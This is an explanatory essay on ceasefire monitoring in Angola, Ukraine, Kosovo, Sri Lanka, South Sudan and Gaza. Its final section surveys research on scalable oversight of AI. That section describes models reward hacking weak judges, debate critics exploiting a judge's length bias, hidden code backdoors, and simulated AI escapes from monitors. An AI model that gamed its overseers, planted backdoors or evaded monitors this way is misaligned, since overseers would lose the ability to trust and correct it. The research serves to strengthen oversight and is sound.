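Angola had tried joint monitoring a generation earlier, with the UN in a much weaker position. Under the peace agreement of May 1991, teams of government and UNITA officers watched the camps where both armies were to assemble. About 350 UN military observers checked that these teams were doing their job, in a country more than twice the size of France. The teams answered to a joint commission in which the two parties decided by consensus. Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union attended as non-voting observers.

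Each side knew a good deal about the other, yet the joint teams did not expose the secret armies that both sides used when they went back to war in 1992. A complaint could not lead to a ruling unless the accused party agreed. Each side may also have hesitated to expose the other's reserves while it was hiding its own. The UN could report that a joint team was missing or idle, but it could not tell from a team's presence whether the team's count was accurate.

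In eastern Ukraine, the SMM took its complaints about blocked roads to the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination. Ukrainian and Russian officers ran the centre from September 2014, and it had no neutral member who could rule on a dispute. Russia also claimed not to be a party, so when Ukrainians complained about shelling from Donetsk, the Russian officers could reply that the guns were not Russia's. The armed groups had their own representatives, but Ukraine did not accept them as equals, so the people who knew most about the guns never had to account for their use.

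Russia withdrew its officers from the centre in December 2017, citing Ukraine's treatment of them and new Ukrainian entry rules for Russian citizens. Recorded violations fell in 2018, which is weak evidence that the centre had done little to restrain the shooting. Its loss mattered more for practical work such as protecting repair crews.

### Local truces for repairs and relief

To arrange a "window of silence", the SMM relayed each side's promise to hold its fire at a named place for a few hours. It then posted patrols nearby, often on both sides of the line, while engineers worked. These windows were not part of the mission's original mandate but became essential for delivering aid and repairing infrastructure, according to *Localized Ceasefires* (2025).

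Such a promise is easy to check because anyone present can tell whether a shell lands near a pumping station during the agreed hours. Nobody needs to know how many guns either side owns. Both sides often wanted the repair, too. The Donetsk Filter Station, for instance, stood between the two armies and supplied water to people on both sides of the line. Like a quiet visit in Nagorno-Karabakh, a quiet morning at the station was no evidence of quiet at other times, but the engineers only needed the firing to stop while they worked.

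In October 2026 Russia and Ukraine agreed to a six-day truce around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied city in southern Ukraine, so that about 2,000 remaining residents could receive food and medicine or leave. After 30 hours the human rights ombudspersons of both countries said there had been no violations. ABC News (2026), in *Ceasefire in Russian-occupied Ukrainian city holds*, mentions no neutral monitor, and Russian forces strictly limited who could enter the city.

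Agreement between two enemies that nothing happened is normally good evidence, since Ukraine would usually be quick to report Russian shelling. In this case, though, both governments wanted President Trump's approval, and the White House credited Melania Trump with brokering the relief operation. Either side might have overlooked a stray drone to preserve the truce. A heavy bombardment would have been much harder to ignore, so the joint statement is better evidence that the truce broadly held than that nobody fired.

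### When the parties' knowledge stops helping

Complaints take little effort to make, so a party can use false ones to waste the monitors' time. Suppose a team can visit ten places a week, and one side adds 40 invented complaints to the other side's ten real ones. If the team chooses at random, it will reach only two of the real ones on average. A commission can discourage this tactic by recording how often each side's complaints prove false and giving priority to the more reliable side. But it should not count every failed complaint as a lie. In Colombia, about 70 per cent of the verified incidents were outside the mechanism's mandate, which suggests that many people did not know the rules.

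Collusion is harder to notice because it produces agreement. Two commanders may each ignore the other's new trench, or both may keep quiet about abuses against civilians. Monitors then need sources who belong to neither army. The Colombian mechanism invited civilians and social organisations to report to it directly, according to UN News' *Colombia* (2016). Neutral members can also appear to take sides. Colombia Reports records that the Colombian government protested to the UN after a video showed observers in UN vests dancing with guerrillas. The dancing gave critics a reason to doubt the observers' findings, though it did not show that those findings were biased.

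People who know what happened may be too afraid to say so. The Institute for Security Studies reports that after fighters stole about 3,000 cattle from civilians in a raid in southern Sudan, many people in the area knew who had profited but kept the details to themselves for their own safety. Officers on a joint team face a similar danger if they must return to the army they have just helped to blame. If they are afraid to contradict their commanders, their signatures on a report of "no violation" are weak evidence that none occurred. A neutral member can reduce the risk by interviewing people separately and reporting what they said without naming them.

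Finally, one side may see much less than the other. Suppose a government and a rebel group each commit 100 violations. The government has aircraft and notices 80 of the rebels' violations, while the rebels notice only 20 of the government's. Even if both complain honestly, the record will show four times as many violations by the rebels. Monitors can correct some of this bias by sending their own patrols and drones mainly to places the weaker side cannot see.

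## Reporting, blame and the effect on the parties' behaviour

After monitors confirm an incident, they must decide whether to publish it, how to word the report and whether to name the side responsible. The SMM had published at least 2,887 reports by the time it suspended monitoring in March 2022, according to *Routine but Consequential* (Verjee, 2024), which draws on the experiences of more than 100 monitors. A former SMM official told Verjee that the parties took the reports seriously enough to argue about their contents. But a party can argue about a report without changing what its soldiers do.

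### From notebook to report

Missions decide how much evidence they need before they report an event. The SMM left some events out unless more than one source confirmed them. A rule like this makes the published findings more reliable, but it makes the absence of a report weaker evidence that nothing happened.

A hypothetical village has two sources who don't influence each other. Each learns of a real incident half the time and passes on a false rumour 10% of the time when nothing has happened. The table shows what a reader who initially gives an incident a 50% chance should believe under two rules.

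| Rule | Real incidents published | False rumours published | Belief if the mission publishes | Belief if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source is enough | 75% | 19% | 80% | 24% |
| Both must confirm | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |

Under the stricter rule, a party can also keep an incident out of the report by frightening just one of the two sources. A mission can limit this problem by publishing unconfirmed reports in a separate list, though this spreads some rumours.

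Editors then shorten the text, because foreign ministries won't read long reports, and choose its tone. The Kosovo Verification Mission opened its daily reports with a paragraph of four to six sentences, which usually began by describing the general mood. In its report for 2 and 3 January 1999, the mission linked individual murders to wider unease without explaining the basis for the link. In the next day's report, it called Kosovo calm without qualification, although people were still being killed. Anyone who read only the opening paragraphs would have thought that the situation had improved overnight.

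Wording can also shift blame up or down the chain of command. Monitors in South Sudan described sexual violence by fighters as a sign of poor discipline, while researchers have argued that it was a deliberate instrument of war. Commanders are guilty of negligence if their fighters are out of control, but of the crime itself if the fighters are following a policy.

The Kosovo mission issued at least 91 daily reports and published none of them. Monitors in South Sudan issued at least 118 reports between April 2014 and August 2018, and at first these were not public either. Verjee, who advised the mediators there, recalls debates over whether to publicise the findings. A commander can correct a mistake raised in a private report without public embarrassment, but can also ignore the report without outsiders noticing. That is a good reason to publish at least the complaints that a party has left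 unanswered.

### What the parties can learn from a report

Verjee argues that reports not only pass on information but also give the parties new chances to comply, because monitors often turn a vague promise into a specific request. On 13 January 1999 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) released eight Yugoslav soldiers it had captured near Podujevo. The Yugoslav army had sent extra troops to the area, and the mission wrote in its report that it expected them to return to barracks, which the ceasefire agreement did not explicitly require. The army could then show good faith by sending them back, and the monitors more or less had to report later whether it had.

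The mission did the same with prisons. Its agreement with Yugoslavia promised full freedom of movement but did not mention detention. After guards refused to let monitors see detainees in January, the mission asked for access to every detention facility on both sides. In mid-February it got into one run by the KLA. In South Sudan in 2018, monitors asked the parties for the size of their forces, their GPS coordinates and the telephone numbers of commanders on the ground. It is much easier to check whether a party has met these requests than whether it has kept a promise to "freeze" its forces in place.

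A party can use the same reports to learn how to cheat. In early January 1999 the Kosovo mission wrote that the Yugoslav army had cooperated fully with inspections at three sites, and from this the army could learn how much it had to show to be judged cooperative. In February monitors recorded that someone was preparing to blow up roads and bridges on two highways, but they did not express outright concern until a month later, and the preparations continued in the meantime.

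Parties can also learn from what monitors leave out of their reports. Child soldiers were common in South Sudan's war, but the monitors first reported on them nine months into the fighting and didn't do so again for almost six months. A commander could conclude that the monitors couldn't detect child soldiers or didn't much care about them.

In October 2022 guards at a camp for assembled troops in Wunaliet, South Sudan, turned monitors away. The monitors reported that nobody had visited for 20 months and that the party had ignored a letter of complaint. Publishing this probably did more good than harm. Verjee points out that it showed other parties how rarely monitors came and how little happened after a refusal. But the commander at Wunaliet already knew how long it had been since the last visit, while outsiders might otherwise have assumed that somebody was checking the camp regularly.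 Publishing the date of the next visit would have been different, because it could have helped the commander prepare.

Verjee's examples show that the reports contained information useful to a violator, but not that any violator used it. The evidence for use is weakest in Kosovo, where the reports were not public. For the argument to hold there, the Yugoslav army would have had to get the information through meetings with monitors or through leaks. The demolition crews may have carried on simply because they had orders to.

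### Whether to name the culprit

The SMM recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021, or nearly 700 a day, according to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, but it did not say who had committed them. This restraint helped the mission survive in an organisation where Russia had a veto, and made it harder for either side to call the monitors partisan. It also meant that each side could treat the total as a record of the other's violations.

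The mission could still report facts that pointed to one side. On 24 January 2015 rockets killed about 30 people in Mariupol, a government-held city on the Sea of Azov. Monitors examined the craters and reported that the rockets had come from areas to the north-east and east controlled by the Donetsk armed group. They did not accuse the group, but readers could infer who was responsible. Most violations left no crater that a patrol could reach, so the mission could seldom report such facts.

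Leaving the violator's name out of a report weakens deterrence, because nobody can punish an unnamed violator. If a mission detects 30% of violations but can name the violator in only half of those cases, the risk of punishment is 15%, below the 20% threshold in the earlier example.

The Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission assigned blame for ceasefire violations. People could take complaints to local committees that included representatives of the government and the Tamil Tigers and were chaired by a foreign monitor. The mission ruled whether each complaint described a violation and published the totals for each party. By the end of April 2007, it had ruled that the Tigers had broken the ceasefire 3,830 times and the government 351 times.

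These totals showed how many violations were attributed to each side, which the SMM's totals never could. The Tigers' largest category was the recruitment of children, and a ruling that named them gave aid agencies and foreign governments a specific demand to make. But a ratio of eleven to one can also mislead, because it counts a forced recruitment and an air raid equally and depends on who felt able to complain. By 2007 the two sides were effectively at war, which readers could not have learned from the totals alone.

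The mission also ruled against Sri Lanka's government in much more serious cases. In August 2006 gunmen killed 17 local employees of the French charity Action Against Hunger in the town of Muttur. At the end of that month the mission concluded that government security forces were responsible, and the government rejected the finding. Such a ruling put a clear accusation on record, but the mission could not make the government act on it, and the government could end the arrangement if it disliked the rulings. In January 2008 the government withdrew from the ceasefire, and the mission closed. By then the government was close to choosing to pursue a military victory, so the rulings were at most a minor reason for the withdrawal.

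On 15 January 1999 Yugoslav security forces attacked the village of Račak in Kosovo, and about 45 Kosovo Albanians died. William Walker, the American diplomat who led the monitoring mission, went there the next morning with monitors and journalists. After seeing the bodies, he called the killings a massacre and publicly accused the security forces that same day. Yugoslavia replied that the dead were KLA fighters killed in battle and ordered Walker to leave the country, but suspended the order after foreign governments protested. Finnish forensic experts later reported no sign that the dead were anything other than unarmed civilians.

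Walker's accusation had far more effect than the daily reports. Within weeks Western governments and Russia had summoned both sides to peace talks at Rambouillet in France, and NATO had renewed its threat of air strikes. The talks failed, the monitors left, and the bombing began on 24 March. Walker's supporters can argue that a cautious report would have concealed a massacre, while critics can argue that he reached a verdict before any forensic examination and made the mission look like a step towards intervention. The forensic findings support Walker on the main point, but because he made the accusation so quickly, Yugoslavia could present the mission's later findings as the work of a hostile party.

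Ten days after Račak, another mass shooting took place at Rakovina in south-western Kosovo. The mission learned of it within days and mentioned it in public, but its internal reports did not follow it up until well after the monitors had left the country. Yugoslav officials attributed the deaths to a traffic accident. Verjee writes that this explanation lacked credibility and that nobody in the mission refuted it. The mission had been very outspoken about Račak but was almost silent about Rakovina, so the Yugoslav forces would have had trouble predicting how it would respond to another killing.

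| Mission | Reporting | Readers | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | At least 2,887 published reports | The public | Named whoever blocked a patrol, but not who had fired |
| Kosovo | At least 91 daily reports, plus public statements | Daily reports unpublished | Named Yugoslav forces publicly over Račak |
| Sri Lanka | Rulings on complaints | The public, as totals by party | Named the government or the Tigers, case by case |
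| South Sudan | At least 118 reports by August 2018 | Not public at first | Named a party in some cases |

Monitors can also take a position between accusing a party and staying silent. In a study of press statements from Sri Lanka and Kosovo, Verjee found that monitors appealed to morality, invoked international norms, used vague categories and chose grammar that played down who was responsible. The monitors knew that the effect of these techniques was uncertain, but used them because the parties, local civilians and the governments paying for the mission all wanted to hear different things.

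A mission can handle blame differently for different kinds of incident. It can name the side that closed a road, as the SMM did. For a shell fired at night, an honest report gives the direction of fire and how confident the monitors are. When the evidence points clearly to one side, as at Mariupol, leaving readers to infer who was responsible protects the mission a little but makes the report somewhat less clear. The case for an explicit ruling is stronger after a massacre, when the victims' families and foreign governments need an answer and the perpetrators are already giving a false one. A separate panel could issue such rulings so that patrols do not have to accuse a commander they may meet at the next checkpoint. The panel would need access to the patrols' evidence and some protection from a veto by the parties.

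### Findings that change little

South Sudan's monitors sometimes named the party at fault. In 2014, they found that government forces were not meeting an obligation to help displaced people return home. The government and the opposition kept fighting. The Security Council did not impose an arms embargo until July 2018, four and a half years after the first ceasefire, so commanders would have had little reason in those years to fear another report.

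Frequent violations can also make each new finding less newsworthy. A former member of the SMM's leadership told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the concept of a ceasefire becomes meaningless once violations are the norm. They conclude that the mission documented violations, as intended, but was not set up to deter them, and that it inadvertently stabilised a violent status quo.

Gaza is a recent test with a much stronger sponsor. A US-backed ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect in October 2025. The Board of Peace, which President Trump established and heads, oversees the plan for ending the war. The Board reports on the progress of its own chairman's plan, so it is not neutral, but this also makes its criticism of Israel, a close American ally, more credible.

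The Board's director-general, Nickolay Mladenov, presented its first report to the UN Security Council in May 2026 and acknowledged that the truce had stalled. In its 12-page second report, of November 2026, the Board accused both sides of failing to keep their commitments, according to Cornwell's *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end Gaza war* (2026). The Irish Times' *Trump's Board of Peace accuses Israel and Hamas* (2026) reports that Israel had carried out near-daily strikes during the ceasefire and that the Board found Hamas fighters had also continued to attack Israeli troops. By the end of November, the death toll since the ceasefire began had reached 1,679 Palestinians, according to local health authorities cited in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

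Some of the Board's demands were specific. It called on Israel to approve pumps, generators and heavy machinery and to decide how civilian police could train and deploy (Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*). It also complained that Israel had not let the Board's interim civil administration into Gaza. Blame is easy to assign in such cases, because everyone knows whose permission is missing. Yet the problems in November were largely the same as in May. In July Hamas had accepted a 15-point plan to give up its weapons, but it still had not disarmed.

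Israel made one concession on 29 November, 12 days after the Board's report reached the Security Council, when it agreed to admit the first troops of an international stabilisation force. Lee and Magdy (2026), in *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments*, attribute the decision to months of American pressure. The report may have added to that pressure, but the timing alone cannot show how much. This was also the part of the plan that suited Israel best. Its foreign ministry said that the force's only mission would be to disarm Hamas, and that reconstruction would have to wait until that was done. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denied that Israel had delayed the plan, and he blamed Hamas.

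If the report had any effect, it was through a government that Israel could not easily ignore. The monitors in South Sudan wrote to a commander about a closed camp and got no answer. A letter from Washington would probably have got one, whatever the quality of its evidence.

### Do monitored ceasefires last longer?

Single cases can't show whether monitoring usually helps, so political scientists have compared many ceasefires. Page Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) examines 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates how likely a peace that has lasted so far is to break down in the next period. After accounting for conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as a decisive victory or a long history of conflict between the two states, Fortna found that ceasefires with stronger provisions lasted longer. These provisions included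 demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes. Verjee cites the book as leading evidence that monitoring makes ceasefires between states more durable.

For civil wars, the main study is *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (Clayton and Sticher, 2021), which compares the provisions of all written civil-war ceasefires between 1990 and 2019 with data on violence. It sorts the agreements into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is little more than a promise to stop shooting. A preliminary ceasefire adds ways of checking or enforcing the promise, such as monitors. A definitive ceasefire also covers what happens to the armies afterwards, such as disarmament.

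Clayton and Sticher's strictest test counts a ceasefire as ended after a single battle death. By that measure, almost 70 per cent of cessations of hostilities had failed within three months, compared with 50 per cent of preliminary ceasefires and 30 per cent of definitive ones. The gap of about 20 percentage points between the first two classes suggests that monitoring may help, but it is not the effect of monitoring alone. Preliminary ceasefires also have other provisions, and the parties who sign them may be more serious. Clayton and Sticher argue that a ceasefire's effect depends on why the parties wanted it as well as on what it contains.

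Verjee cites Clayton's *Pause for thought* (2025), a background paper for a meeting of mediators, for the finding that the presence of third-party monitors is the factor most strongly correlated with how long ceasefires last. Clayton also argues that ceasefires are hard to achieve and maintain without meaningful political engagement. If monitors tend to arrive together with that engagement, the engagement accounts for part of the correlation.

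Nobody assigns monitors to ceasefires at random, and this could distort the comparison in either direction. Imagine 100 easy ceasefires, 80% of which last with or without monitors, and 100 hard ones, 20% of which last either way. If monitors go to 60 of the easy ceasefires and 20 of the hard ones, 65% of monitored ceasefires will last and only 40% of the others, so monitoring will look very effective even though it made no difference.

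If the monitors instead went to 20 easy and 60 hard ceasefires, and raised each one's chance of lasting by ten percentage points, only 45% of the monitored ceasefires would last, compared with 60% of the rest. A reader of the raw figures would wrongly conclude that the monitors were doing harm.

Estimates of monitoring's effect could be biased upward or downward. Monitors need consent, and the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2025), in *Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements*, notes that the parties negotiate the monitoring arrangements. Parties who want a ceasefire to last should be more willing to accept intrusive monitors, which makes monitoring look better than it is. But outside governments have little reason to pay for a mission where peace looks safe, which would make monitoring look worse than it is. In a 2008 book on civil wars, Fortna found that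 peacekeepers tended to go where peace was hardest to keep, and that they still cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Many of those peacekeepers were armed and did far more than observe, so the estimate can't be assumed to hold for a few dozen monitors who only observe.

Researchers can adjust for difficulties they can measure, such as the number of deaths in the war, but they cannot easily measure how much a leader wants peace, which is probably the most important difference between ceasefires. What happens after a mission leaves is sometimes more revealing. The UN left Eritrea in 2008 after the Eritrean government had made its work impossible, and Eritrea and Ethiopia did not return to full-scale war before they made peace in 2018. Monitors were evidently not essential to preventing a war there, although one case is weak evidence of their average effect.

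Monitoring probably helps on average, since studies of different kinds of war find correlations in the same direction. The size of the effect is much less certain. Most plausible explanations for the correlation involve parties who have something to lose, so it gives little reason to expect monitoring to help once a mission's hosts have stopped wanting a ceasefire.

### Violations meant for the monitors

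Monitoring could improve ceasefires on average and still provoke some violations. Verjee sets out this possibility in *Theorizing conflict opponent noncompliance from ceasefire monitoring* (2025), a general theory not limited to attacks on cameras and drones. Other researchers had already sorted violations by motive: leaders seeking military advantage, units retaliating, factions trying to wreck the peace, and soldiers pursuing local quarrels. Verjee adds violations whose intended audience is the monitors or the people who read their reports.

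One motive for violating a ceasefire is to send the other side a message. A direct attack may bring retaliation, so a party might instead move troops or fire a few shells where monitors are sure to notice. The monitors then report this, and the other side takes the report seriously because the monitors are credible. Better monitoring makes this tactic more attractive because it makes the reports more credible.

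A party may also use small-arms fire in one place to keep monitors from looking for its heavy weapons elsewhere. Monitors are easy to distract in this way because their job is to report incidents, and at a quiet depot there are none to report.

The third motive is to test what monitors can detect. A party could move one howitzer and wait to see whether and when the monitors report it. The party may be preparing to cheat, but it may also want to know whether the monitors would catch its enemy doing the same, or a commander may want to show unruly subordinates that violations get noticed.

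Finally, a party may test whether anyone will punish violations. It commits a minor one, then watches how the monitors describe it and how foreign governments react. If nothing happens, it has learned that a larger violation may also go unpunished. Egypt may have drawn this conclusion from the slow American response at Suez in 1970. The response to the first few violations therefore matters more than their military importance suggests.

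Verjee presents these as explanations of how monitoring could produce violations, and does not estimate how often it does. Some evidence fits these explanations. One person whom Friedrich and Mackiewicz interviewed said that Russia often stepped up military activity before meetings where it negotiated with Ukraine and the OSCE. That looks like a message to the negotiators, who could have seen the escalation in the SMM's daily figures. But shelling also puts pressure on the people under fire, so Russia could have had the same reason to escalate without any monitors.

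The explanations make different predictions. A party that wants to hide a violation would commit it away from patrols, while one that wants to send a message would commit it near them. A party that wants to test the monitors would do so soon after they arrive or change their methods, and stop once it has its answer. The monitors' own records cannot show which explanation is right, because they mostly cover what happened near the monitors. Researchers would need an independent list of explosions, such as the one seismologists compiled for northern Ukraine, to see whether shooting really rises where a patrol appears.

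The theory and the statistics can both be right, because Fortna studied whether war resumed, and a ceasefire can survive many small provocations. Verjee accepts that monitoring generally correlates with durability and objects only to the assumption that more or better monitoring must bring more compliance. The two findings would conflict if attacks meant for the monitors often killed people or led to retaliation that the parties could not stop, but nobody has yet counted how often that happens.

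## Experiments with overseers weaker than the AI systems they judge

A ceasefire monitor who gets into a depot can recognise a howitzer, but a person checking an AI system's work may look at a mistake without noticing it. A long program can take more time to review than anyone has, and a scientific claim may require expertise that the reviewer lacks. Scalable oversight is meant to let a person or a weaker AI system judge such work despite these limits.

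Developers need these judgements both to train models and to use them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an overseer scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Developers increasingly use a second AI model as the overseer. If the overseer cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

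Researchers need questions with known answers to measure an overseer's accuracy. They withhold the answers from the overseer and count how often it judges correctly. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well overseers would judge questions that nobody can answer yet.

### How a debate works

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. They reply to each other for a set number of rounds, then a weaker judge picks the winner. In training, the winner gets the reward. The method relies on the hope that the judge can check a criticism it could not have found itself.

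*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One model writes the code, and another claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a library that does not behave as the first assumes. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

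Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. Judges in earlier experiments did worse under consultancy than under debate, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is.

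Early debate experiments also often hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped in these experiments, but helped less when the judge could read the whole text. Some of the early gains therefore came from retrieving evidence, which is easier than helping a judge to reason.

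### Which judges benefit

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

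Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the wider topic. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. At 57.6% accuracy, one person's verdict after a debate should move an undecided reader only from 50% to about 58% confidence in that verdict. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted their votes.

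AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both models knew most of the answers beforehand, so debate had less room to help them than it had with people. But Carro and colleagues also tried giving AI judges false beliefs and putting them in panels, and found no reliable benefit. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one.

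Elasky and colleagues had more success with AI judges, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic commented on it and could agree or disagree. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In one of these three pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, and the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%.

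In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation may also account for the AI judges' disappointing results in the other experiment. A judge can test a suspected bug by working through the code, but it can't check a disputed fact about mirror life that way.

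A weak judge may do better when two models try to settle their disagreement than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and a judge reviewed the result. With the weakest judges, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger groups of judges it trailed debate by 3.7% and 2.8%. It also gives the judge less protection if both models agree on a wrong answer.

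### Training a model through debate

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly once a model has trained for thousands of steps to get high scores from it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

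In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. The model's reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

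With a critic, the judge's accuracy held up for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an automatic checker scored answers against the true ones. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the checker: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). Kenton and colleagues consider this two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the true answers could not tell when accuracy had started to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

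An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the author answered the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from such rebuttals, perhaps because they tested models without further training, while Kenton and colleagues' model had time to learn how to use the extra round.

The critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training would probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

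### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate has a more basic weakness when the dishonest side chooses how to break down the problem. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 steps, one of which is flawed, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the claim is false, but under the original rules he must choose one step to challenge, and he has only a one in a hundred chance of picking the flawed one. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and sides with Alice. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

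In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she cannot find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

In the example, Bob can give every step a 99% chance of being right. Alice cannot show that any of these figures is wrong, because she does not know where the flaw is either. If the errors are independent, 100 such steps have only a 37% chance of all being right. The judge then has good reason to doubt the conclusion, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

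However, he could defeat a correct argument in the same way if Alice could not justify more than 99% confidence in each step. The protocol therefore works only for claims that have at least one "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win for such claims. They also prove that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even when the argument is not stable. The protocol therefore fails by rejecting true claims, not by accepting false ones.

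The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The result is about idealised players in a mathematical game. It does not show that training will produce models that play well or that people will judge the final small claims correctly.

### Success rates at a fixed capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They then rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into an expected chance of winning:

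P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If the overseer and the system have equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1, so the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The chance is 24% when the system is 200 points ahead and 1% when it is 800 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore also took a general rating for each model from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They plotted skill in each game against this general rating, separately for overseers and the systems they oversaw. They treat skill as flat until a system can play at all, then rising in a straight line, and levelling off once the system has mastered the game.

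The table shows the estimated success rates when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a hidden flaw that a model put into a program | 10.0% |
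| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, whereas random play would almost never win the other games, so debate's much better figure is not directly comparable with theirs. The slopes are more encouraging for debate, because stronger debaters did not win more often against a given judge, while stronger judges made fewer mistakes. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped models more as attackers than as inspectors, mainly because stronger models produced more hidden flaws that worked, rather than because they hid them better.

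The rates in the table take into account oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Adding stages helps only in some games, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer is 200 points better at a game than a system of equal general ability, skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and the system to be overseen is 500 points more capable than the overseer. The system is then 300 points ahead at the game, and direct oversight works 15% of the time. With a model of intermediate ability added, each of the two stages has a 43% chance of success, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, the chance that all succeed falls to 16%.

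The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models are several generations old, they behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to, and in the escape game another language model made up the consequences of each move. The more useful finding is that the same gap in general ability can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate helps the overseer to judge better. Weak-to-strong training accepts the overseer's mistakes and relies on the stronger model to see past them. A small model first learns a task from correct answers, then labels a new set of examples, getting some of them wrong. A larger model trains on those labels. Researchers also train a second copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. EleutherAI, a research group that has studied the method, gives the standard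 measure, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover none of it. The student can beat its teacher because it may already have the relevant knowledge from earlier training, in which case it only needs to learn from the labels which task to do. In the first experiments, published in 2023, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but much less when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer.

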